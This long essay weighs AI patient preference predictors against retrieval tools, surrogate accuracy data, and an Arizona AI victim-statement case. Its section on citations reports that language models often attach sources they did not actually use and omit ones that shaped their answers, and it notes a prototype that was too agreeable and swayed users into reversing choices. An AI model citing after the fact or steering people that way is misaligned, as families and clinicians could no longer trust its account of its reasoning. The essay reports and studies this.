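Beatrice Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this kind of search should replace the P4, the language model fine-tuned on one patient's texts. She requires that a P4's answer match what the patient would have chosen and rest on evidence from the patient's own record instead of correlations across a population. Using the patient's own record was supposed to make the P4 better than a PPP.

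If the record contains evidence that bears directly on the decision, a P4 may well reproduce it, but someone could read that evidence instead. They would also learn more by reading it, because fine-tuning strips out who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. The P4's designers want to give important material extra training passes, but Marchegiani answers that anyone who already knows which material is important can read it themselves.

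If the record contains no such evidence, the base model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing. The answer may still be right. In her example, a patient who orders Chinese food and watches horror films might refuse life support, as people with those habits tend to. But a P4 that does this works like a PPP while appearing more personal. The user can't tell whether the record contained such evidence, since the answer is fluent either way. Methods for tracing a model's output to its training text either need too much computing power or fail when the model paraphrases.

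Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed, and she left no advance directive. In the first version of the case, Alice had a long exchange with a close friend about a right-to-die story in the news a month before the crash. She wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A P4 would correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but the message is better evidence because her family can see that it was recent, private and part of a serious conversation.

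In the second version, Alice never wrote about medicine, dying, religion or anything related, but the P4 reports, with the same authority as before, that she wants to stay on life support.

Marchegiani considers the third version, in which the evidence conflicts, the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching in messages and posts. More recently she told a friend she had doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to reproduce the view that appears most often and answer that Alice would want to be kept alive.

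That prediction is probably too simple. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, rather than favoring whichever view is most common in its training text. If the builders leave dates and recipients in the text, the model can learn that Alice writes one thing to her mother and another to her friend. Its answer may then depend on whether the question reads like a message from the mother or from the friend. This fault is different from the one Marchegiani describes, but hardly more reassuring.

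### Predicting text and predicting choices

Nathaniel Sharadin had already pointed out, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, that a prompt's wording can affect the answer. Models respond to features of a prompt unrelated to its content, such as politeness and punctuation. Research he cites found that models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. A consultant and a patient's brother could therefore ask the same thing in different words and get different answers. Careful testing of prompts would help, but fine-tuning can change which prompts work. Each P4 would be fine-tuned separately, so a wording that worked well for one patient's P4 might fail for another's.

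Sharadin also doubts that a system built to predict text can predict choices. The original case for P4 was that language models are made for prediction, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences. He points out that models of the atmosphere are made for prediction too, and nobody expects them to predict medical preferences, however much data they get. That comparison goes too far, because people write about their choices and their reasons, so a model that predicts their writing has to pick up something about both, while air pressure carries no information about medical preferences. Still, the interview simulations in the previous section beat simple guessing on survey questions but not in the games for real money, which is the sort of failure we would expect if Sharadin is right.

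Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply to Sharadin and other critics. Their paper came out a month before Marchegiani's and doesn't address her dilemma. They accept that wording matters and want systematic tests of prompts, techniques that combine several prompts, and training for the people who ask the questions. They add that the framing of a question also sways human surrogates. To test whether a P4 can predict choices, they would ask competent people what they would want in carefully described situations, then compare their answers with the predictions of a P4 and of human surrogates. The next section covers the first trials with patients. Such trials can show how accurate P4s are on average, but not whether Ruth's own P4 is right about her.

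Another critic had worried that a fine-tuned model would fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues say this technical problem can be addressed, since builders can adjust how strongly fine-tuning overrides the base model. That may help when the person's record conflicts with those common views. But if the record doesn't cover the subject, as with Ruth and feeding tubes, more training passes over her emails would mainly make the answer sound more like her.

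### The Patient Preference Retriever

Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, a system that searches a patient's digital record and shows what it finds verbatim. In her example, a clinician asks whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and little chance of recovery. The program returns quotations under two headings, one for statements suggesting that she may not have wanted treatment and one for those suggesting that she may have. The sample output includes a July 2021 email to Alice's sister about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines", and a message to her partner about not wanting to leave her children alone. Each quotation has a date, a source and a link. The relatives and clinicians then decide what the quotations show about Alice's wishes.

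Marchegiani thinks the retriever is more transparent than the P4, because anyone can open the original message. She takes no side on whether a P4 can respect a patient's autonomy, but she argues that if drawing on the patient's own words is what matters, showing those words does it better. She concedes that the retriever is worse for privacy, since a search could display messages about an affair that a P4 might only hint at. The retriever may also leave the family with two lists and no answer. She regards this as a strength, because a single confident answer would hide that the evidence was mixed.

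The sample output involves more interpretation than it seems to, because quoting a document exactly doesn't settle what it is evidence of. The output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and her remark to new colleagues about the importance of her faith as evidence for it. But plenty of people register as donors and still want doctors to do everything possible first.

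Even a clearly relevant quotation may not be a decision. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports that the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, warned that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish. Funer and Hempeler contrast predictions with preferences that patients have deliberately formed, reflected on and authorised for later use. Most of what a search could find in Ruth's inbox wouldn't meet that standard. When she wrote to her sister about May, for example, she wasn't leaving instructions for her doctors.

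### What a search can miss

Embedding models can match texts by subject but are bad at distinguishing a statement from its negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with a negated version. Eight of nine models scored the original as more similar to the negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model scored the negation 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88.

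A harder test uses pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, with one question for each passage. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so guessing scores 25 per cent. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and gets no credit. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the models that compare single vectors scored below 25 per cent.

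The retriever Marchegiani outlines turns the clinician's question into two statements, one that the patient would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and one that the patient would not, and collects the passages closest to each. Because the two statements would have very similar vectors, both searches would tend to return the same passages, which is a serious problem for this design.

A language model that reads the passages after the search does much better. The best one that van den Elsen and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 77 per cent. In *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a search combining three methods ordered only 11 per cent of pairs correctly, but this rose to 59 per cent after a small language model graded the top 20 passages. Both language models are well behind the best current ones, which probably make fewer mistakes. Marchegiani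 allows for this kind of design, but it puts a model's judgement back into the process, so the family should read each quotation before they trust the heading above it.

Ranking can also reproduce the fault she finds in fine-tuning. Suppose Alice wrote 200 messages in line with her church's teaching and three that expressed doubt. If the program shows the ten closest passages, all ten may come from the 200. Builders can reduce this risk by making the list cover different dates and recipients.

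There is a mathematical limit as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that if each passage has one vector of fixed length, some combinations of passages may never come out on top together, whatever the question. To make every combination of k passages from a record of n possible, a vector needs at least

log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

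numbers, where C(n, k) is the number of possible combinations and 2γ is the required gap in score between the passages that the program should return and the rest. With a gap of 0.2, a record of 100,000 passages and a list of 100 require at least 329 numbers. Many embedding models use more than that, but this is a minimum, and in one of their experiments the real requirement was more than four times as high. A family looking for ten similar remarks in an inbox is unlikely to reach the limit. It matters more when the relevant passages have little in common, such as a remark about May, a donor card and a joke about getting old.

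A search can't find what Ruth said only at the kitchen table, so an empty result doesn't show that she had no view. Unless the builder sets a minimum score, a basic vector search returns the nearest passages, however irrelevant, instead of an empty result. If those passages were about beans, the son would at least notice that they were irrelevant.

The privacy problem is worst in the third version of Alice's case, where the most important messages express doubts about her faith that she hid from the relatives who would read them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. That protects Alice's secrets, but the reviewer would have to choose between revealing them and leaving her family to decide without the best evidence.

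### Clues that no single quotation shows

The dilemma holds only if relevant evidence must directly express the patient's beliefs or commitments. Much of what people write is less direct. Ruth might complain about a friend's carers, refuse help with her shopping, and remark that she dreads being a nuisance. None of these settles whether she would want a feeding tube, but together they may suggest an answer.

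Suppose there are five such remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the tube as from someone who would accept it. Starting from even odds, one remark raises the probability of refusal to 60 per cent. All five raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The 88 per cent figure holds only if the remarks are independent, since five complaints from the same bad week provide little more evidence than one. A relative reading a list of quotations would have to weigh the remarks unaided, and a search for "feeding tube" might not find them.

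Earp and colleagues originally expected a P4 to do this by inferring the structure of preferences behind everything a person writes. Some evidence suggests that language models can. In the study by Park's team, the interviews gave some basis for inferring far more survey answers than participants had stated outright, and a search would have found only the stated ones. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work on app permissions, in which a model given general statements such as "I am very careful about sharing information" matched users' decisions up to 88 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often refusing every request would have matched, but a person's general attitude can clearly bear on a decision they haven't mentioned.

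Marchegiani's second requirement makes such an inference suspect, because the step from "dreads being a nuisance" to "would refuse a tube" relies on what other people who say such things tend to want. But a daughter who reasons from her mother's character also relies on what she knows about people in general, so the requirement, applied strictly, would rule out much of what human surrogates do. A narrower objection to fine-tuned models still holds. We can ask the daughter how she reached her conclusion, but a P4 can't reliably show which remarks it used.

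### Simulations that show their sources

Marchegiani's complaints about lost context apply mainly to fine-tuning. A model with the record in its prompt can use dates, recipients and the surrounding conversation. In the third version of Alice's case, it could consider that her doubts were recent and that she hid them from her family. Vector search can select which passages to include, so the prompt doesn't have to hold years of messages, which Marchegiani says probably wouldn't fit. *InterviewSim* (2026) includes such a method, which finds the past answers most similar to a new question and gives them to the model before it replies.

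Selecting material may even work better than supplying all of it. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) predicted how persuasive people would find a message. Retrieving useful records about a person and turning them into a profile worked substantially better than giving the model the person's latest 10 to 500 records in raw form.

Guo and Metaxas (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the main methods on more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Fine-tuning better matched the volunteer's style in daily chat, while methods that looked up past material did better on opinions and preferences. None of them passed as the real person, though they did much better when the judges were strangers. A single volunteer is weak evidence, but the result supports Marchegiani's distrust of fine-tuning. It also favours a combination that she leaves aside,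 in which a model answers using material found by a search.

A system that looks up what the person said can cite its evidence. *HEART-Bench* (2026) gives a model dated memories from a person's life and asks it to predict that person's decision and name the relevant memories. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that predicts that a patient, John, would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. It cites an email from 6 June 1990 in which John wrote about a friend's father after a stroke. Earp and colleagues call this reason relevant but not decisive, and want people to weigh it against everything else those people know about John.

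John's family can check whether the email exists and supports the prediction, but they can't easily check whether the model used it to make the prediction. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the source. A model could predict John's refusal from its general training and then attach an email that happens to fit. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) also counts the opposite error, in which a model leaves out something that influenced its answer.

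Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to stop them from attaching citations after the fact. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way against the models they were built from, on four datasets. The share of such citations didn't clearly change in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and rose by three percentage points in the other. A family can roughly check for this by removing the cited email and asking again. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the email.

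Marchegiani is right that the family needs only the email when it settles the matter. Otherwise, they have to take a step in the model's verdict on trust. A simulation seems most useful for pointing out passages that may belong together, so that relatives can read them and judge whether they do. How often that would help is unknown, because the retriever is still a proposal and has no results to compare with a simulation's.

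### Facts about the options and verdicts on them

Retrieval is more reliable for questions about the options than for questions about the person. Ruth's doctors can look up how many stroke patients her age survive a year with a feeding tube and how many learn to swallow again, but no database contains her opinion on whether such a year would be worth having. The two kinds of answer are easy to confuse because the same program can give both in the same chat.

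A lawyer deciding whether to settle a case can look up precedents, which are earlier rulings on similar questions. *GANDR* (2026), which presents a system for answering legal questions, notes that even when a search finds the right passage, a model can cite it for a claim the passage doesn't support. The system therefore audits each claim separately and withholds a draft that fails. If the lawyer instead asks a simulated judge who will win, the reply can't be checked against a ruling until the real judge decides.

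A financial adviser can look up a fund's price, fees and worst year, but has to predict whether a client would panic and sell after a 30 per cent fall. The client's account history may show what she did in the last crash, so it is worth checking before anyone simulates her.

A manager with a new proposal can look up what the product costs to make and which similar proposals the chief executive has rejected, with the dates and the reasons given. A simulation of the chief executive can add a guess about how they would respond to the new proposal. Unlike Ruth's son, the manager can check that guess by asking the real person.

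## Can a simulated patient stand in for one who cannot speak?

Without the program, Ruth's son would have been in the same position as most relatives of unconscious patients. A doctor explains the options and asks whether the patient left an advance directive and, if not, what she would have wanted. The decision may be about a feeding tube, a ventilator (a machine that breathes for the patient) or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which staff press on the chest and may give electric shocks to restart the heart. A decision about a feeding tube can usually wait a few days, but there is no time to think about CPR once the heart has stopped.

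Surrogates are involved in more than three-quarters of end-of-life situations, according to *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025). Most people never write an advance directive, and directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Decades of effort to change this have achieved little. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning (the conversations and forms meant to record people's wishes early) makes treatment more likely to match those wishes.

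Even a relative who knows the patient's wishes may not pass them on. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2026) quotes a man whose mother had said she wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her final hours, he contradicted her and, in his words, "mistold the doctor."

### How often surrogates are right

Researchers usually put surrogates' accuracy at about 68 per cent, a figure from a review of studies conducted between 1966 and 2005 in which surrogates predicted patients' wishes in hypothetical scenarios. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, say surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases. Being wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin if a question has only two answers.

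Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. Meier and colleagues compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. They found that 41.8 per cent were wrong about where their partner wanted to die. Fewer, 27.3 per cent, were wrong about whether their partner wanted CPR, though others said they had no idea. People did best, with 81.3 per cent right, on whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if doctors thought the partner unlikely to regain mental capacity.

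That last result is less impressive than it looks, because 94.6 per cent of the sample would forgo such measures. Someone who knew nothing about these people and always answered "forgo" would have beaten their partners by 13 points. If the Swiss figures apply to Ruth, who has had a stroke, and her doctors are that pessimistic, the best guess is that she would refuse the tube. A simulation is then useful only if it can identify the one person in twenty who wouldn't.

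Surrogates are also more confident than they should be. More than 80 per cent of the Swiss respondents believed they knew their partner's treatment preferences rather well or very well. Out of three questions, those who answered "very well" got only about half a question more right than those who said they knew little. Earlier studies found that surrogates often assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. Talking about these preferences beforehand makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but it may not make them more accurate.

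Doctors do worse still, according to the older review. One reason may be that their own preferences differ from their patients'. In *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, a Swiss survey, 54.6 per cent of health professionals said they would refuse resuscitation for themselves, whereas most older Swiss people want it. A doctor who relies on personal preference to guess for a patient without relatives will tend to err towards refusal.

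These decisions are also hard on the people who make them. A guest on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, cited data suggesting that a quarter to a third of surrogates afterwards have symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which can last for months or years. Distress is greater among those who don't know what the patient wanted. So a predictor that a family trusted could help them even if it were no more accurate than they are.

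### From the PPP to the P4

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor in 2014, after reviewing attempts to get more people to write advance directives and finding the results poor. The predictor needed nothing from the patient in advance except basic facts such as age and sex. Early evidence suggested that predictions based on these facts alone might be as accurate as those of relatives.

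Later proposals added more personal data. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) credits Lamanna with suggesting that machine learning could draw on health records and social media. Supporters pointed to a finding that a program using only people's Facebook "likes" judged their personalities better than their spouses did. Critics objected that statistics about a group don't reveal one patient's own reasons, and the P4 was a response to this objection. *Patient preference predictors revisited* calls the development a "race for Px", in which each new version uses more detailed data in the hope of getting closer to what the patient wants.

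For a decade this was almost entirely a debate between philosophers. The first machine-learning predictor with published accuracy figures appeared in 2025.

### The Swiss predictor

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained three versions of a model. The first used demographic facts, the second added information likely to be in a health record, and the third, "personalised" version added richer data on the person's preferences, including how much they minded being a burden or dying alone. The researchers split the sample into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and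 all three versions were more accurate than the participants' partners.

Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, puts accuracy at around 58 per cent for partners, above 60 for the demographic version and above 70 for the personalised version. It also reports that demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors. The personalised version can still be more accurate because many weak clues about someone's values can together add several points.

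The gap of about 12 points between the partners and the best predictor arises partly because many partners answered "I don't know", which counted against them, while the predictor always gave an answer. Meier and colleagues used a smaller part of the same Swiss survey, so their figures allow a rough comparison.

| Who or what answers | Right about CPR |
|---|---|
| Partners, counting "don't know" as a miss | about 58% |
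| "Yes" for everybody | about 63% |
| Partners who gave an answer | about 68% |
| The best predictor | 70.6% |

The third row assumes that 58 per cent of partners were right and 27.3 per cent were wrong, which leaves about 15 per cent who didn't know. On that assumption, partners who gave an answer were almost as accurate as the predictor, and their accuracy matched the figure from the old review. The predictor was about seven percentage points more accurate than assuming that everybody wants CPR, as hospitals generally do in an emergency.

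A family could also use the predictor only when it had no answer of its own. Families would probably accept this limited role most easily. If the predictor is as accurate for those patients as for others, overall accuracy would be about 68 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent if "yes" were the fallback answer.

The system applies standard statistical methods to survey answers and doesn't simulate anyone, despite the name of its third version. It predicts only whether a person would want CPR in their current state of health, not whether Ruth would want a feeding tube.

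### Language models and patients' choices

A language model can in principle answer any question about treatment. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several respects. A cancer patient, for example, might choose between a drug that offers more months of life and one with milder side effects. GPT-4 saw a sample of each patient's choices and predicted others with an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent after five sample questions to 64 per cent after ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the options differed more obviously.

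GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do better. The more serious problem is that the 50 patients were artificial. The researchers generated them from the answers of real cancer patients, and artificial patients are likely to choose more consistently than real ones. In a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say the roughly 70 per cent accuracy was for patients with similar preferences. They say it remained unclear whether a model could predict individuals who want different things, which is the ability that matters for a proxy.

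*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a simulation can stand in for a patient. Its participants decided which patients should receive a kidney, and language models were given 20 of a participant's decisions before predicting more. The examples improved the models' predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained separately on each person's 20 decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy, or 76 per cent when participants could also decline to choose. So the examples contained enough information, but the language models failed to use it. These were decisions about strangers, and people may reason differently about their own deaths. Still, if Ruth had once answered 20 well-chosen questions about tubes and ventilators, a simple program trained on her answers might have predicted her choice better than a simulation.

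In a different kind of test, experts judge whether a model's advice fits what a patient has written down. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, a model recommended treatments in 50 scenarios with simulated patients. Reviewers rated its recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Scores were highest when those values were written as a short free-text narrative. That may help with designing a form, but a reviewer's impression that advice fits a patient doesn't show that the patient would have chosen it.

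### When the surrogate gets help

A 2026 experiment compared surrogates with an AI system that used "dilemma training", a method in which the system learns from how a patient resolves difficult cases. Twelve pairs of patients and surrogates took part. The system's choices matched the patients' in 81.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 55.0 per cent for surrogates alone and 61.7 per cent for surrogates who had the system's help.

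These percentages match 49, 33 and 37 right answers out of 60, or five decisions per pair. If those counts are right, the help gained the surrogates four right answers in total, which is fewer than one pair's five decisions and could easily be chance. The system's lead of 16 answers over the unaided surrogates is less likely to be chance. But the margin of error on the system's score would be about ten points either way if all 60 decisions were independent, and it is probably wider because one patient's five answers are related. If the test cases resembled those the system had learned from, it also had an advantage over surrogates who had never heard the patient discuss such things.

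The surrogates would have scored 81.7 per cent if they had repeated the system's answers, so they must often have kept their own. Overconfidence is one likely explanation. The surrogates had no particular reason to believe that a program knew their mother or husband better than they did, and they could not tell from an individual answer whether it was correct.

Some surrogates may also believe the prediction and still not follow it. The US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) describes a survey about hypothetical elderly patients. When a physically impaired patient's preferences were unknown, 72 per cent of respondents said the surrogate should choose life-extending care, and 23 per cent still recommended it when they knew the patient preferred comfort care. A more accurate simulation would make no difference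 to these people, because they already know what the patient wants.

In this experiment, surrogates advised by the system were 20 points less accurate than the system alone. That is a problem for the usual assurance that a simulation will only advise, because the patient gets the surrogate's lower accuracy when the surrogate makes the decision. Giving the system more authority would close the gap, but it would also remove the person who might notice an absurd answer.

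### What fifteen people wanted from a proxy

Sim and colleagues studied how people would use such a proxy if they could train it themselves. They recruited 15 people in their forties, fifties and sixties, most of whom had experienced serious illness themselves or in someone close. Six could not name anyone they trusted to act for them. Each participant told ACPAgent, a prototype running on GPT-4o, what made daily life worthwhile, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in disagreement. In each, they chose whether to have CPR, saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons, and gave it feedback for the next round.

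The reported agreement between ACPAgent and participants was 86.7 per cent, or 65 of 75 decisions. In nine of those 65, however, ACPAgent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then accepted the recommendation. ACPAgent matched participants' prior choices 56 times, or 75 per cent. Giving everybody the more popular answer in each scenario would have matched 53 times, so using information about participants' values gained only three decisions.

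The nine reversals may be the most important result. ACPAgent may have helped people to think, or its fluent explanations may have led them away from what they wanted. Either way, agreement after the fact is a poor measure of whether a program can predict someone. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a Singapore project to develop a P4, cites the 86.7 per cent without mentioning the reversals.

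Participants asked for more detail about the illness, the likely suffering and the cost, sometimes more than any doctor could know. One wanted the answer as a percentage, because a bare yes or no felt like a verdict. Another complained that ACPAgent was too agreeable and never challenged him. Few of the requests were for a machine that simply decides, and several participants valued ACPAgent mainly as a way to work out their own views or to start a conversation with elderly parents who refuse to discuss death. One woman said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling".

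Others wanted the simulation to have authority. A woman who had seen heart failure and lung disease in people close to her said she would trust it over doctors and over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Sim and colleagues group the roles people imagined into a decision aid, a teaching tool, a legal proxy and a proxy that needs human sign-off. Participants often moved between these roles during a conversation. They also worried about who would own the system and whether anyone could steal the data. One participant said her trust would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it, a sensible standard that an unconscious patient can't apply.

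### An answer nobody can confirm

Every accuracy figure in this section comes from people who could speak for themselves or from invented patients. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check their predictor on the patients who need it. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and the patient can't say. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so even her own answer doesn't establish what she would have said before it.

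They reply that the same difficulty affects surrogates and every other method. Besides the comparison on competent people described earlier, they suggest recording the preferences of people who are close to losing capacity, then asking them again if they recover. This is a good proposal, though researchers would have to approach people at one of the worst moments of their lives.

People making hypothetical choices may also not understand what they are choosing. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* examined the CPR question in the Swiss survey. Of the older adults who answered, 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation. Only 9.3 per cent knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital has at most a one-in-four chance of leaving hospital alive after CPR. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. A predictor trained on such answers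 scores well by reproducing choices that rest partly on a mistake.

Earp and colleagues say a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the person to choose otherwise. Their example is a patient with a morbid fear of needles, whose refusal of an intravenous drug shouldn't count against giving it once she is unconscious. That is reasonable for needles, but it makes survey answers an unreliable test of a P4's accuracy. If someone chose CPR in a survey and a P4 correctly predicted that they would refuse it once they knew the odds, the prediction would be scored as wrong. Nobody has yet shown how to score a prediction of deeper values.

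A system designed to correct misinformed choices could also easily mistake a considered choice for an error. One woman in the ACPAgent study chose CPR in most scenarios although she knew that it seldom works. Her husband had died, and she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried.

Preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 70 per cent of end-of-life preferences are stable over time among patients who have advance directives. If the other 30 per cent switched to the opposite choice, a perfect record of patients' earlier wishes would match their later ones about 70 per cent of the time, roughly the same as surrogates and the Swiss predictor. The figures come from different studies and questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that patients changing their minds explains some of what looks like surrogates' ignorance. Within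 a single session with ACPAgent, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference they had entered.

Earp and colleagues see this as an argument for the P4, since it could use material from the patient's last weeks, while a directive may be many years old. Recent material would help if people wrote about changing their minds. If Ruth grew more attached to life after her first grandchild was born but wrote only about the baby, a simulation would have to infer the change, and a search of her messages would probably miss it.

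Showing people the predictions while they can still correct them would avoid part of the problem. Ballantyne and Style, two of the P4's critics, suggested that it could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The approved directive would no longer be a guess, and someone who has never managed to start the form might manage to correct a draft. The risk is that people may approve a draft they would not have written, as ACPAgent's nine reversals show.

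### What clinicians object to

Patients seem more enthusiastic about preference predictors than doctors. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent wanted a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, while 15.2 per cent opposed it. In a study of 26 experienced surrogates, 21 were in favour. Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive treatment or that the system would be biased against minorities. In another survey, German anaesthetists and internists were more hesitant. They worried that nobody could explain how the system reached its answer and that patients would lose their individuality, but they also thought it might make decisions more objective and save time.

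In This Week Health's *Physicians Debate Use of Digital "Clones" to Assist With Medical Decisions*, physician Emily Moin warns against relying on AI for such decisions because it may misrepresent a patient's values and displace conversations that families and doctors need to have. Another critic argued that the P4 is useful only if it removes clinicians from the decision, because their involvement brings back the panic and bad reasoning it was supposed to avoid. Earp and colleagues argue that this is a false choice, since a predictor can improve a decision that people still make. The dilemma-training result suggests that the critic is at least partly right, because most of the system's advantage disappeared once people were making the decision.

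The opposite worry is that people will defer too much. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* questions whether a P4 would relieve surrogates or make their decision harder. A wife who was sure of her husband's wishes might doubt herself if the P4 predicted something different, and then feel she had to justify her view to the doctors. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, that using the P4 would normally be optional, and that a mismatch could reveal whether a surrogate is following the patient's wishes or their own. One of their reviewers was not persuaded and called the P4 a Pandora's box, because people can feel pressured to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues accept that risk and propose small, controlled trials to measure such pressure before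 any wider use.

The two sides also disagree about how accurate a predictor must be. The P4's designers first wrote that it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Several critics want a clear margin, at least when a hospital uses the system to challenge a relative or settle a family dispute. Earp and colleagues now concede that their case is strongest if the P4 is significantly better. They suggest that an accuracy of around 85 per cent, the figure from the first interview study by Park's team, would put it well ahead of most surrogates. But that figure isn't comparable with the 68 per cent for surrogates, because it was measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, while the surrogate figure is simple agreement. The newer interview simulations matched people's answers to 72.8 per cent of survey questions, none of which asked people to choose a treatment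 for themselves.

For patients with no relatives or friends to speak for them, the standard for using a simulation can reasonably be lower, because the alternative is a doctor's guess or a default rule. But these patients also have nobody to object when the prediction is wrong.

### Does any hospital use one?

No hospital appears to use such a system for real treatment decisions yet. The best-known American project is at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is studying whether AI models can predict what patients would want, with the aim of helping staff and families understand those wishes. This Week Health describes the models as still in development, and Ahmad's team has not published an accuracy figure that can be compared with the Swiss one.

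Other groups are no further along. As of early 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their detailed prototype. NUS Medicine says a proof of concept is under way for the Singapore P4, which it describes as a "patient co-pilot" that learns through scenarios and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. Researchers at the University of Zurich and its hospital focused on severe brain injuries and concluded that significant ethical and practical obstacles remain before routine use.

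That covers only official use. Ruth's son didn't need anyone's approval to put six years of emails into a program and read its answer aloud to her doctors. No hospital counts how many relatives do the same.

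## What standing does a simulated person have in legal decisions?

When Ruth's son read out the program's reply, her doctors took words she had never written as her own. An Arizona judge did something similar in May 2025 with words attributed to a dead man, and an appeals court has since ruled that he was wrong to. The ruling is a useful guide to how courts may treat programs that predict what a person would have said, although nobody in that case used AI to make such a prediction.

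### A dead man addresses his killer

In November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, got out of his car at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, after an altercation with another driver, Gabriel Horcasitas. Horcasitas shot him dead and later claimed self-defence. A court threw out the first guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

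American courts let a victim's family describe their loss in victim impact statements before the judge sets a sentence. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered 48 statements from people who had known him but struggled to write her own. In Michigan Public's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025), she said she hadn't forgiven Horcasitas but could imagine her brother forgiving him, so she wrote a script for her brother instead.

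Wales's husband and a business partner made the video in a few days, using several AI tools, a recording of about four and a half minutes and the photo from Pelkey's funeral. They trimmed his beard in the image because it was causing technical trouble, and they inserted a laugh. Wales wrote every word spoken by the AI-generated face and voice, and in doing so she exercised much the same judgement as a patient's surrogate.

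The video came last at the hearing. The likeness said that it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Wales deliberately didn't have it say that Pelkey forgave Horcasitas, as Martinson reported in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025). She thought her brother would have forgiven the man, but she felt that the choice was her brother's to make.

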